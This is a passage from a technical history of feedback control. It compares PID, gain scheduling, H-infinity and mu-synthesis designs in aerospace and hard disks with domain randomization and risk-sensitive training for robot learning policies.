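The three terms are proportional, integral and derivative. The truck's cruise controller from the earlier examples has only the proportional term. On a hill that takes 1 km/h off the loaded truck's speed at every step, a gain of 0.5 leaves the truck 2 km/h too slow, because the proportional term holds the throttle open only while there is an error. The integral term grows while an error remains, so it keeps opening the throttle until the truck is back at the set speed. This works whatever the truck weighs, provided the loop is stable. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing and damps swings in speed.

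PID controllers dominate the process industries, such as refining and chemicals, because engineers can usually tune them without a model of the plant. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), the tuning rules are well established and all the major vendors supply software for them. In the best-known rule, which John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published in 1942, the engineer switches off the integral and derivative terms and raises the proportional gain until the plant oscillates steadily. For a purely proportional controller, the engineer then halves that gain, which gives a gain margin of 2. The test finds the stability limit on the real plant, so it involves no model error at the time of the test.

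The finished controller is also easy to inspect. Each gain has a visible effect, so an operator who sees slow recovery or ringing has a good idea which gain to change. A certification reviewer can read the whole control law in one line and check its stability margins by classical methods.

### Gain scheduling

One set of gains rarely suits an aircraft or a rocket, because its dynamics change with speed and altitude. In gain scheduling, engineers pick a number of operating points, tune a simple controller for each, and program the computer to interpolate between the gains as the flight proceeds. The small European launcher VEGA works this way. Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues (2016), in *Structured H-Infinity Control Based on Classical Control Parameters*, model its turning motion with two numbers. The first, a, measures how strongly the airflow pushes the nose further off course, and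 the second, k, measures how strongly the swiveling engine nozzle turns the rocket. If the rocket is to respond at a natural frequency ω with damping ζ, the gains have to be

k_p = (a + ω²)/k and k_d = 2ζω/k

Both a and k change during the climb, so these formulas give a schedule of gains. They also give the stability margin. The nozzle's effect can fall by a factor of up to 1 + ω²/a before it can no longer counter the airflow. With ω² = 3, for example, this factor is 4 when a = 1 but only 2 when a = 3. VEGA is hardest to control about 55 seconds into the flight, when a is largest.

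A reviewer can check each operating point as a separate linear loop, which makes gain scheduling nearly as easy to certify as a single PID controller. But these checks don't prove that the rocket is stable between the points or while a and k are changing. Similarly, a mu test that assumes constant errors doesn't prove stability when the errors vary over time. Engineers test these cases in simulation.

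### The IFAC survey

In March 2018 the Industry Committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its 77 members how much practical impact various control methods had, and 66 answered. Samad (2018), in *IFAC Industry Committee*, reports these shares:

| Method | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
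| Model-predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

Model-predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a sequence of upcoming commands within the actuators' limits, applies the first command, and then plans again. It often runs on top of PID control. In a petrochemical plant, for instance, MPC may set the target temperatures and flows while PID loops hold them.

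Opinions of robust control differed between industries. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 36 percent of respondents with aerospace experience saw a high impact, compared with 10 percent in the automotive industry and 9 percent in the process industries. The aerospace figure represents five of only 14 respondents.

These figures reflect the opinions of committee members, about half of them academics, not counts of working controllers. Some respondents gave even MPC a low rating, although a 2003 review had already listed several thousand applications. Samad and colleagues conclude that control specialists often don't know about successes outside their own field, partly because companies keep them confidential. The survey is therefore good evidence that PID is widespread, but weaker evidence of how rare robust control is.

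A later IFAC survey asked what would drive the next generation of products. Cost reduction was among the top three answers in seven of eight industries, and ranked first in aerospace, energy and the process industries. The groups were again small, with only five respondents in aerospace. If the answers are typical, a new control method sells better by saving engineering hours than by improving performance. The H-infinity methods of the 1980s and 1990s required many engineering hours.

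### Why H-infinity methods stayed rare

Airbus used H-infinity control on several spacecraft from 1998 on, but not in daily production. Its engineers often preferred to tune a simpler controller by brute-force search. Falcoz, Pittet and colleagues (2015) explain in *Systematic design methods of robust and structured controllers for satellites* that the H-infinity calculation produced controllers with too many states for the flight computer, that the weights were hard for nonspecialists to choose, and that the method was difficult to use when results were needed quickly.

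Their example, a telecommunication satellite with long, flexible solar panels, illustrates the problem with the number of states. Mu-synthesis gave a controller with 75 states, but the software had room for only 8. Removing the other 67 lowered the gain margin from 1.84 to 1.40, against a requirement of 2, and raised the loop gain at the panels' fast vibrations from 0.40 to 0.72, above the limit of 0.5. This loss of robustness was not visible in Airbus's simulator, where the reduced controller had practically the same overshoot and settling time as the original.

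To choose weights, an engineer has to turn a customer's requirements, such as response time, pointing accuracy and gain margin, into curves over frequency. Navarro-Tapia and colleagues note that published designs seldom explain this step in detail and that it usually takes some trial and error. They consider this an obstacle to industrial use, because a team that has to verify a controller needs to understand how it was tuned.

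Certification and old equipment also favor familiar methods. Commercial aircraft still fly with gain-scheduled PID loops, which Samad and colleagues attribute at least partly to certification and the long testing it requires. Aircraft and power plants can operate for decades, so a new controller has to work with their existing sensors, computers and software. Embedded processors are often several generations behind desktop ones. A carmaker that finds a flaw in its control software may have to recall every car, whereas a chemical plant can employ an engineer to watch and adjust its one controller.

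However, robust control may still contribute a good deal to an aircraft with a PID controller. Samad and colleagues point out that engineers use advanced methods extensively to design and verify such controllers. The Airbus A350, which entered service in January 2015, also has a certified program that detects faults in the actuators of its control surfaces. The program uses a filter based on robust control theory to estimate the actuators' physical parameters, but it does not steer the aircraft.

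### H-infinity and mu-synthesis in service

H-infinity control spread furthest where a simple controller did not perform well enough or where a small improvement was worth a lot of money. According to Falcoz and colleagues, Airbus used it in 1998 to steady the aim of SILEX, a laser communication system, and in 2003 to control the orientation of the Mars Express probe during orbit maneuvers.

The Ariane 5 rocket's first controller for rigid motion was an LQG design. *Thrust Vector Control for Flexible Launch Vehicles* (Diz, Theodoulis and Simplício, 2026) lists the lack of guaranteed margins among the drawbacks of LQG that led launcher engineers to robust control. Ariane 5 adopted an H-infinity controller after a test flight in 2001, and *Structured Control for Future European Launchers* (Ganet-Schoeller, Desmariaux and Combier, 2017) reports better performance and lower development costs.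 But the team had to keep its design model simple to limit the number of states in the controller.

Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle, a cargo ship, flew five missions to the International Space Station between 2008 and 2015 with a robust controller for all six degrees of freedom. According to Samad and colleagues, it docked to within about 2 centimeters, compared with 8 or 9 centimeters for the Russian Progress and Soyuz. It also used optical sensors that measured distance by the travel time of light, so the controller may account for only part of the difference.

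The largest application by far is in hard disks. Since 2007 Seagate has shipped billions of suspensions, the thin arms that hold the reading heads, with mu-synthesis as the main method of feedback control. The uncertainty set is almost literally the set of drives the factory makes, which all run the same control algorithm but vibrate a little differently. Nobody will retune a drive once a customer has it. Because the design calculation is shared across so many drives, it adds very little to the cost of each, even if it is expensive.

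A more recent case is Proba-3, a European mission in which one spacecraft blocks the Sun for a telescope on another. *Robust Control Design Methodology for the 6DOF Flight Formation of PROBA 3* describes how the mission's designers used H-infinity and mu-synthesis to control position and attitude together. ESA's *Proba-3 achieves precise formation flying* (2025) reports that the two spacecraft later held formation to within millimeters for several hours without control from the ground. The result also depended on very good sensors and thrusters.

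### Structured H-infinity synthesis

In 2006 Apkarian and Noll published a method for structured H-infinity synthesis, which keeps the H-infinity objective but lets the engineer fix the form of the controller in advance. A practical PID controller has four adjustable numbers: the three gains and a time constant that keeps the derivative term from amplifying fast noise. A full-order controller for a plant with 10 states, one measurement and one command has 121. For a PID controller, the method adjusts only the four, searching for the stabilizing controller with the lowest weighted norm. MathWorks added the method to MATLAB as the function hinfstruct in 2010 and added a second function, systune, in 2012.

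The structured problem is harder than the full-order one, even though it has four unknowns instead of 121, because it is not convex and the full-order problem essentially is. For many practical forms, even deciding whether any controller of that form stabilizes the plant is NP-hard. The objective is also not smooth where two or more peaks in the frequency response are equally high, and the optimizer tends to end up at such points because lowering the highest peak often raises another. An ordinary downhill search follows the slope of only one peak at a time and can zigzag or stall there. Apkarian and Noll's algorithm uses the slopes of several peaks to find a step that lowers all the competing ones. It still finds only a local optimum, so a better controller of the same form may exist.

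For the satellite with flexible panels, Falcoz and colleagues used the new software to design a controller fixed at 8 states from the start. Its gain margin of 2.01 and loop gain of 0.43 at the fast vibrations met the requirements that the reduced-order mu controller had failed.

They also tried a version closer to Airbus's usual practice, replacing the ball of plants with a list of more than 1,000 that covers different panel angles and worst-case combinations of parameters. The computer first designs a controller for a few of these plants. The engineers test it on the whole list, add the plants where it performs worst to the design problem, and repeat until the controller meets every requirement. This gave practically the same result, a gain margin of 2.05, and needed less expertise in mu-synthesis. Like the scenario approach, it designs for the worst case over a finite list. But the engineers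 choose the plants deliberately instead of drawing them at random, so no formula gives the probability that the controller will fail on a plant outside the list.

Rocket engineers have to design controllers for many moments of the flight and interpolate between them. A local optimizer can make this awkward because it may find quite different gains for two neighboring moments. Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues start at the moment of greatest aerodynamic pressure and work forward and backward from there, using each controller as the starting guess for the next. On a simulated launcher, their structured controller reduced aerodynamic loads by 5 to 15 percent and total nozzle movement by about 60 percent compared with an older full-order H-infinity controller. The older controller had also met all its requirements, so those requirements left room for improvement.

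In their VEGA study, Navarro-Tapia and colleagues aimed to reproduce an existing controller. They wrote the H-infinity weights in terms of the familiar quantities ω, ζ, a and k, and ran the software for two moments of VEGA's third flight. It returned the gains the rocket had used. Because they had built the weights around the response of that kind of controller, the match is not independent evidence that the old gains were optimal. The method does let engineers start from a controller they trust and add requirements one at a time, such as tolerance of stronger wind or of errors in a.

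### Rosetta's new controllers

The best-known use of the structured method is on Rosetta, the European probe launched in 2004 that reached comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko in 2014. Its original controller for orbit maneuvers was already an H-infinity design. In 2011, during a maneuver shortly before a 31-month hibernation, the probe turned so far off target that its computer switched to safe mode. Engineers found that one thruster was producing about 7.4 percent less force than expected. Because the thrusters fire in parallel, a weak one turns the probe, and the controller could not compensate well enough. The loop remained stable, but its pointing error was larger than the mission allowed.

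Airbus designed new controllers in March 2014, after the probe had woken up. The controllers had to fit the existing flight software, which allowed five second-order filters for each axis. The engineers included the weak thruster in their list of plant models, along with the expected 30 percent loss of thrust in all the thrusters since launch. In simulations of the fault, the largest pointing error on the worst axis fell from 3.41 to 0.75 degrees. The old controller would have triggered safe mode again. Ground control uploaded the new controllers in May 2014, and a 40-minute test maneuver confirmed the improvement before the probe began its final approach.

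Apkarian, Noll and Falcoz write in *How We Saved the Rosetta Mission* that Airbus and the French space agency had failed to solve the problem with their own software, and that only hinfstruct made suitable controllers possible. Two of the three invented the method, and the paper gives no details of the failed attempts. An earlier account by Falcoz and colleagues describes the work more modestly, as a rapid refinement of an existing controller. The new design also used better information about the thrusters than the 2004 design, so some of the improvement may have come from that information rather than the method. The flight data show that the new controllers worked, but not that the mission would have failed without hinfstruct.

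### How launcher teams validate a controller

A rocket controller has to pass two kinds of tests before it flies. In the first, engineers calculate stability margins on linear models. Diz and colleagues, who use data representative of VEGA, require the nominal model to stay stable when the loop gain doubles or halves. They then vary the aerodynamic parameters by 20 percent, mass and balance by 2 percent, and most other quantities by 10 percent, and accept much smaller margins on these altered models, a factor of 1.41 for a rise in gain and only 1.06 for a fall. These margins can be smaller because they only have to cover errors that are not among the listed variations, whereas the nominal margin has to cover all model errors.

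The second kind of test uses a detailed nonlinear simulator. *Advances in launcher guidance and control design* (Marcos, Navarro-Tapia and colleagues, 2019) describes the process for the VEGA rocket. Engineers linearize the model every 10 seconds along the trajectory, tune a controller at each point and schedule the gains. They then simulate the complete rocket in Monte Carlo runs, drawing the uncertain parameters at random for each flight. VEGA's simulator has more than 120 of these parameters.

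To compare new controllers with the existing one, Marcos and colleagues ran four sets of 500 simulated flights. Each set had a different wind profile but reused the same 500 draws of the other parameters, so the 2,000 flights cover only 500 different rockets. By the formulas for random sampling, 500 independent flights without a failure would still allow a failure rate of up to 1.4 percent, at 99.9 percent confidence. A sample of this size is enough to compare two controllers, but far too small to show that a launch is safe.

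Launcher teams also run vertex simulations, in which they set parameters to the ends of their ranges. With 120 parameters there are more than 10³⁶ combinations, so engineers have to select the ones they expect to be dangerous. In one extreme test, Marcos and colleagues pushed all the simulator's uncertain parameters in the same direction and added the wind from VEGA's fifth flight. Every adaptive controller they tried lost the rocket, but a linear parameter-varying controller, a robust design that allows for flight conditions changing at up to a stated rate, completed the mission. If each parameter were equally likely to be above or below its nominal value, random draws would practically never produce this combination.

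## 2016 to 2026: Domain randomization in robot learning

Rocket engineers simulate hundreds of randomly altered rockets to test a finished controller. Domain randomization uses the same kind of simulation earlier, while a learning algorithm is still adjusting the policy. Roboticists began combining it with deep neural networks around 2016, although a doctoral student had worked out the main idea for much smaller networks in the 1990s.

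### The training procedure

1. Build a simulator of the robot and calibrate it against measurements. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), this usually comes first, so that the random variations can cover the real robot.
2. Choose which parameters to vary and a range for each.
3. Draw a value for every parameter. Together the values define one simulated plant.
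4. Run the current policy on that plant for one episode and record the states, actions and rewards.
5. Do this for many plants in parallel, then change the policy's weights so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more likely.
6. Go back to step 3 with the new weights, until the average return stops rising.
7. Copy the policy to the real robot and run it without further training.

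The timing of randomization varies. *Push the Limit* (2026), a paper on humanoid sprinting, randomizes some parameters once when the simulation starts and others at every reset, and pushes the robot every 5 to 10 seconds.

*SSR* (2026) gives the following randomization ranges for a humanoid robot that crosses difficult ground using a depth camera. All values are drawn uniformly except the pixel noise, which is Gaussian.

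| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass added to the robot's base | −2 to 12.5 kg |
| Center of mass of the base | ±10 cm |
| Mass of each link | 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal |
| Center of mass of each link | ±1 cm |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal |
| Gains of the joint controllers | 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal |
| Ground friction | 0.2 to 1.25 |
| Delay of commands | 0 to 2 control steps |
| Push every 12 seconds | up to 0.4 m/s |
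| Camera position | ±1 cm |
| Camera orientation and field of view | ±1° |
| Noise on pixels where the robot blocks its own view | standard deviation 10 cm |

Convention seems to determine some of these numbers. Four other humanoid papers from 2026 use the same friction ranges, 0.3 to 1.6 before the foot slips and 0.3 to 1.2 while it slides: *X-WBC*, *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, and *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation*, which takes its settings from an earlier paper. If the two coefficients are drawn independently and the software doesn't correct them, the sliding coefficient is higher on about 35 percent of the simulated floors. Real floors rarely behave like that, so these ranges, like many uncertainty sets, include plants that hardly ever occur.

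### Noisy simulations in the 1990s

Researchers in evolutionary robotics tested populations of small neural networks and bred variants of the best ones. This took days on a real robot, so they tried simulators. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey compared three levels of simulated noise for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They scored out of 10 how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation. On a light-seeking task, the scores averaged 5.6 with no noise, 7.8 with the noise level they had measured, and 5.4 with twice that level. The scores are subjective, and each average covers only five runs. One controller evolved without noise relied on turning exactly 90 degrees each time to circle the arena, which the real robot could not do. Another, evolved with double noise, needed the extra noise to push its sensor readings over a threshold,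 and the real robot mostly jittered on the spot.

Adding more noise to a simulation doesn't necessarily help, because a controller can come to depend on noise that is always there. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed changing the simulation between trials instead. He divided a simulation's features into those that correspond to something real and those that fill gaps in the model. The first kind should vary a little, so that the controller tolerates errors in them. The second kind should vary so much that a controller can succeed reliably only by ignoring them.

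In one of Jakobi's tests, the Khepera had to remember which side a light had been on and turn that way at a T-junction. He simulated only straight corridors, in about 300 lines of code. Where the real junction would have affected the infrared sensors, the simulated sensors returned high, low or random values, depending on the trial. After four hours of computing, equivalent to 17 months of driving, the resulting controller succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot. In a harder test, a camera-guided robot had to approach a triangle and avoid a square under flashing lights. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Controllers evolved earlier on the real robot, under steadier lighting, had failed completely once the lights flashed.

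Jakobi's method allows for features that the simulator models badly, as long as the designer knows which they are and the task can be done without them. He also warned that with too much variation, no reliable controller would evolve.

### Randomized images and randomized physics

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to camera images. They trained a network on crude computer graphics to locate objects on a table, randomizing the colors and patterns on every surface, the lights, the camera positions and the clutter. They argued that if the simulated scenes differ enough, the real world may look like one more variation. On real webcam images the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm using the network picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

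Accuracy depended heavily on what was varied in training. Networks trained without clutter were off by 7.2 cm when other objects were on the table, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. Random pixel noise made almost no difference. Tobin and colleagues moved the arm with standard motion-planning software rather than a trained feedback policy. Sadeghi and Levine had already flown a real quadrotor in 2016 with a policy trained on varied simulated scenes, but its task, avoiding walls, takes less precision than grasping.

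In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomized the physics instead. They trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters, including link masses (a quarter to four times nominal), joint damping (0.2 to 20 times nominal) and puck friction (0.1 to 5). The policy had a memory, so it could adjust to the plant it was controlling by observing how the arm and puck responded. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on 100 processor cores.

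| Policy | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, everything randomized | 89% | 28 |
| Memory, link masses fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Memory, puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Memory, time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| Memory, no sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| No memory, everything randomized | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, nothing randomized | 0% | 10 |

The policy trained without randomization also had no memory, so it should be compared with the 67 percent result, not the 89 percent one. The effect is still large, even with so few trials. The two largest losses came from removing small, fast variations rather than the wide ranges for mass. The random time between actions added only 1 to 8 milliseconds on average to a 40-millisecond step, and the sensor noise was 5 percent of each signal's normal variation. A control engineer would expect timing to matter this much, because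 delay reduces phase margin.

### Automatic widening of the ranges

Choosing randomization ranges by hand is slow, and the ranges may fit only one version of the robot. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested orientations, and it averaged 18.8 successes before dropping the block or getting stuck. When the company reran the same policy a year later, after changes to the hand and its setup, the average was 4.0.

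Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of randomization ranges. Their algorithm starts with a single calibrated simulator, so every range has zero width. From time to time it sets one parameter to one end of its current range, draws the others at random from theirs, and records how well the policy performs. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. It widens the range by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the average is below a lower one. By the end of training on the cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the cube from 49 to 66 mm.

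On the block task, a policy trained with the 2018 ranges averaged 2.7 successes on the real hand, and one trained with automatic ranges for the same time averaged 13.3. A much longer run with automatic ranges reached 32.0. The first two policies scored nearly the same in simulation, 42.5 and 40.5 out of 50, so their simulated scores did not predict the difference on the real hand.

For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software computed the moves and the policy had to carry them out. In 10 trials using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces, the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, twice. It completed at least half of the scramble in 6 of the 10. With cameras alone, the hand completed no full scrambles. Training took the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice.

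The algorithm widens a range for as long as the policy performs well enough, whether or not real hands and cubes vary that much. The final ranges therefore measure the policy's tolerance in simulation and are not an estimate of model error. They also don't guarantee success for every combination of values within them. The algorithm tests one parameter at its limit while the others are random, so the policy might still fail when several parameters are extreme at once.

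The policy's memory further complicates the comparison with robust control. The policy flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after some practice than on its first attempt, and it slowed down again when Akkaya and colleagues erased its memory or changed the physics. It is therefore closer to an adaptive controller than to a fixed one, but it lacks even the conditional stability proofs that the adaptive algorithms of 1980 had.

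### A quadruped that needed no randomized dynamics

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, questioned whether all this variation was necessary. They trained trotting and pacing policies for the four-legged Laikago robot on one nominal model, and both worked on the real robot. An earlier team had failed to transfer the same kinds of motion to the same robot without additional adaptation.

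Xie and colleagues then measured how much error the trotting policy could tolerate. In simulation it stayed up with an average of 9 kg of added mass or 17 ms of added delay, and the one policy they tested on the real robot tolerated 10 kg and 16 ms. The actual delay was usually below 4 ms and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was typically accurate to within 5 percent, so the policy already had enough margin for the errors they expected.

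Two design choices explained much of the difference from the earlier work. Xie and colleagues gave the policy an estimate of the body's velocity and used soft joint controllers, with a gain of 40 instead of 220. When they removed the velocity estimate, the pacing robot fell sideways. When they raised the joint gain to 160, the trotting robot moved stiffly and occasionally kicked a foot backward in the air, because the foot had not yet landed when the policy expected it to be on the ground. Randomizing mass, inertia, joint gain and delay did not fix either problem. Lowering the gain is also control engineers' usual response to a poor model.

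Randomization also lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, an example of the conservatism familiar from robust control. But randomizing only the delay, up to 20 ms, raised the tolerated delay from 17 to 32 ms. Xie and colleagues therefore advised varying only the parameters found critical in simulation tests. They expected faster motions such as running and jumping to leave less margin for error.

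Later humanoid projects follow this advice only in part. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) varies link masses by only 2 percent, far less than the fourfold range Peng and colleagues used, but it varies joint stiffness by 30 percent and ankle damping by a factor of two in each direction. The robot in *Push the Limit*, which sprints and corners sharply, trains with sudden velocity changes of up to 1 m/s and on bumpy or sloping ground. These settings are evidence of what worked on each robot, but without comparison runs it is unclear which were necessary.

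### Parameter boxes and norm-bounded balls

The ranges in domain randomization form a box with one dimension per parameter. Every plant in the box is the same simulator with different parameter values, so it includes an effect such as a loose gear only if someone wrote an equation for it. An H-infinity ball can include effects that the equations leave out, but only as deviations from a linear model.

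In the earlier cart example, the controller commands a speed of c times the position error. If the motor's strength is uncertain, the plant is k/s, with k drawn from 0.5 to 2. In a simulator without delay, the error decays at the rate kc, so every positive gain c is stable for every k in this range, and a higher gain always corrects errors faster. A learning algorithm rewarded for small errors will therefore raise c until something else in the simulator, such as the length of its time step, limits it.

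Suppose the real motor responds after a 0.05-second delay. The limit on the total gain kc is again 31.4, so with k = 2 the controller gain c has to stay below about 15.7. At c = 20, the real cart's swings double roughly every 0.2 seconds. Widening the range of k to 0.1 to 10 would not have exposed the problem, because those plants are all stable too without a delay.

A multiplicative ball centered on 1.25/s handles this case well if it is just large enough at each frequency to cover all values of k from 0.5 to 2 and all delays up to 0.05 seconds. The small-gain test then guarantees stability up to c = 15.70, which is practically the exact limit. The same guarantee covers a slow amplifier or a flexible mounting, provided its effect stays within the bound. The engineer has to know how large such effects might be, but does not have to simulate them.

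### Random delays, pushes and noise

Roboticists can fill part of this gap by adding crude versions of the missing physics, most directly a random delay. *RPL* (2026) trains a humanoid with control delays of 0 to 20 ms. HoloMotion-1 and SSR use delays of up to two control steps, or 40 ms at 50 commands per second. On the cart, stability would require a gain below 39 for delays up to 20 ms and below 20 for delays up to 40 ms, so neither range would be wide enough for a real delay of 50 ms.

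Even randomizing over the correct range may not be enough. If the simulator draws delays uniformly from 0 to 50 ms, only about 3 percent of the simulated carts are unstable at c = 20, and that may be too few to change the average return much.

A delay can also approximate other slow components. In the Rohrs counterexample, the neglected component delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds. Replacing it with a pure delay of that length gives a stability limit of 6.3 for the feedback gain, safely below the true limit of 17. But a delay never makes a signal larger, so it cannot approximate a resonance that amplifies one frequency.

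Randomizing motor strength in simulation exposes the policy to errors in gain. *ExtremControl* (2026) multiplies the stiffness of each joint controller and the strength of the motor by separate random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. The torque for a given position error can therefore range from 0.64 to 1.44 times nominal, although only about one draw in 300 exceeds 1.4. By comparison, VEGA's engineers require their nominal loop to tolerate a doubling or halving of the gain.

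Zero-mean random pushes are external noise, which leaves the optimal LQR gain unchanged. They help with a walking robot because its dynamics are nonlinear. The pushes put the robot in awkward positions that it would seldom reach by itself, so the policy gets practice in recovering. But they don't make up for missing information. When Xie and colleagues added sideways pushes while training the policy that lacked a velocity estimate, the robot still fell.

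Sensor noise discourages high gains, because a high gain passes more of the noise on to the motor. For the cart without delay, let w be the intensity of random disturbances and v the intensity of the sensor noise. The mean squared position error is

kcv/2 + w/(2kc)

Averaged over k from 0.5 to 2, this is smallest at c = 0.86√(w/v). With w = 1 and v = 0.001, training would push the gain toward about 27, which is unstable on the real cart at k = 2. With four times as much noise, it would push the gain toward about 14, which is stable. Noise can therefore protect against an unmodeled delay, but nothing in the simulator indicates how much is needed.

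OpenAI trained its robot hand with all of these methods except pushes of the whole robot, and also modeled motor backlash explicitly. Akkaya and colleagues added disturbances generated by neural networks with random weights. Their output can depend on what the hand is doing, so it can feed back into the loop much as unmodeled dynamics do. But training against a sample of these networks doesn't cover every perturbation within a norm bound, as the H-infinity test does.

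### Contact, saturation and cameras

The small-gain theorem allows nonlinear errors, but standard H-infinity synthesis needs a linear nominal model. A linear model is usually a good approximation for a satellite turning slowly. It fails for a walking robot at every step, because the floor exerts no force until the foot lands and a large force immediately afterward. To include both cases, an uncertainty ball around one linear model would have to be so large that it would probably rule out any useful controller.

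A simulator computes these forces directly, and the engineer can vary the parameters that determine them. For a humanoid that walks and handles objects, *ViLoMan* (2026) draws the time constant of each contact from 15 to 30 ms and its damping ratio from half to twice the nominal value. It also varies the friction and damping of door hinges. Motor limits are even simpler to include. The simulator caps torque at the motor's maximum, so a policy that relies on more torque performs badly in training. Linear H-infinity synthesis leaves out such limits, as Stengel and Marrison's controller D illustrated.

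Domain randomization can also handle systems with many moving parts. The simulated Rubik's cube has 66 degrees of freedom, and OpenAI made only a rough attempt to match its physics to a real cube. The engineers did not have to derive a linear model for each way fingers can touch the cube. The method instead required months of computing on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

Cameras are perhaps the clearest case where randomizing a simulator is easier than bounding its error. A useful bound on the difference between a rendered image and a real one, at each frequency, would be hard even to formulate, but the lights, colors and camera angles are easy to vary. Without such variation, OpenAI's vision network estimated the cube's orientation with an average error of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With it, the average error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8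 degrees on real images.

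## 1973 to 2026: Worst-case, average-case and risk-sensitive training

Suppose an engineer has trained two policies in a randomized simulator. Policy A has a loss of 10 on 99 percent of the simulated plants and 100 on the remaining 1 percent. Policy B has a loss of 12 on every plant. Standard domain randomization compares the mean losses, so it favors A. An engineer who worries about the rare plants can replace the mean with another measure.

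| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.9 | 12 | A |
| Exponential, β = 0.01 | 11.4 | 12 | A |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 19 | 12 | B |
| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 54 | 12 | B |
| Worst case | 100 | 12 | B |

The mean of the worst 10 percent of outcomes is an example of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. The worst tenth of A's outcomes consists of 1 percent at a cost of 100 and 9 percent at a cost of 10, which average 19. The exponential measure is

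(1/β) log E exp(βJ)

where J is the cost, E is the mean over plants, and β sets how much extra weight high costs get. For small β it is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, it approaches the worst case. In this example the choice switches from A to B at a β of about 0.016. That number would change if the engineer measured costs in different units, so β is harder to choose than a percentage.

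Both measures can also be read as the highest mean cost that an opponent could cause by changing the probabilities of the plants. For the mean of the worst 10 percent, the opponent may multiply any probability by up to 10. The bad plants then make up 10 percent, and A's mean cost is 19. The exponential measure subtracts a penalty for changing the distribution, and a larger β makes the penalty smaller. The opponent raises the share of bad plants to 2.4 percent at β = 0.01 and to 98.8 percent at β = 0.1. These measures therefore give some protection against a wrong distribution, but not against plants that the simulator never produces, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

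### Rare failures and capped costs

Over an infinite time horizon, a controller that is unstable on any plant of positive probability has infinite mean cost, so even minimizing the mean rules it out. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, note that the LQR cost rises to infinity as a controller approaches the edge of instability. An algorithm that only lowers the cost therefore cannot cross that edge. When the plants are randomized, the mean cost likewise keeps such an algorithm among the controllers that stabilize every plant of positive probability.

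Robot simulators usually remove this barrier. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes that the cost of each step is bounded and that later steps are discounted. With a maximum cost of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total cannot exceed 100. Failing on one plant in a thousand then adds at most 0.1 to the mean cost, so a policy that does this can still have a lower mean than one that never fails, if it does slightly better on the other 999.

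In the cruise-control example, suppose the truck is empty on one trip in a thousand and the simulator caps the squared speed error at 100, in units where the gusts have variance 1. The gain k = 1 is best for the loaded truck but makes the empty truck unstable. Its mean squared error is about 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100, or 1.10. The best gain that keeps the truck stable both loaded and empty is about 0.65, with a mean squared error of 1.15. The optimizer therefore picks k = 1, and it would do so for any cap below about 149.

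Minimizing the mean of the worst 10 percent of trips corrects this. It makes an empty trip count ten times as much, as if one trip in a hundred were empty. The resulting gain is 0.626, the same as in the earlier average-case example, and it keeps both trucks stable.

A time limit on episodes works much like a cap, mainly when the instability is slow. If the speed error doubles at every step, its square grows a millionfold in 10 steps, and even a rare failure dominates the mean. But if the error grows by 1 percent per step, its square is only about seven times as large after 100 steps. In a short episode, such a plant may look almost the same as a stable one.

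### Exponential cost and H-infinity control

Control theorists first used the exponential measure for random disturbances on a known plant. According to *Risk-sensitive control, single controller games and linear programming* (2023), Howard and Matheson studied exponential costs first, and David Jacobson introduced them to control engineering. In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (1973), Jacobson replaced LQR's expected quadratic cost with the expected exponential of the quadratic cost. He found that the optimal controller is still linear but its gain, unlike LQR's, depends on the strength of the noise.

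For the loaded truck with the LQR cost x² + u² at each step and gusts of variance σ², the optimal gain satisfies

k² + k = 1/(1 − 2βσ²)

With β = 0, this gives the LQR gain of 0.618 regardless of the gusts. With β = 0.05 and σ = 1, the gain is 0.667. Doubling the gust strength to σ = 2 raises it to 0.884.

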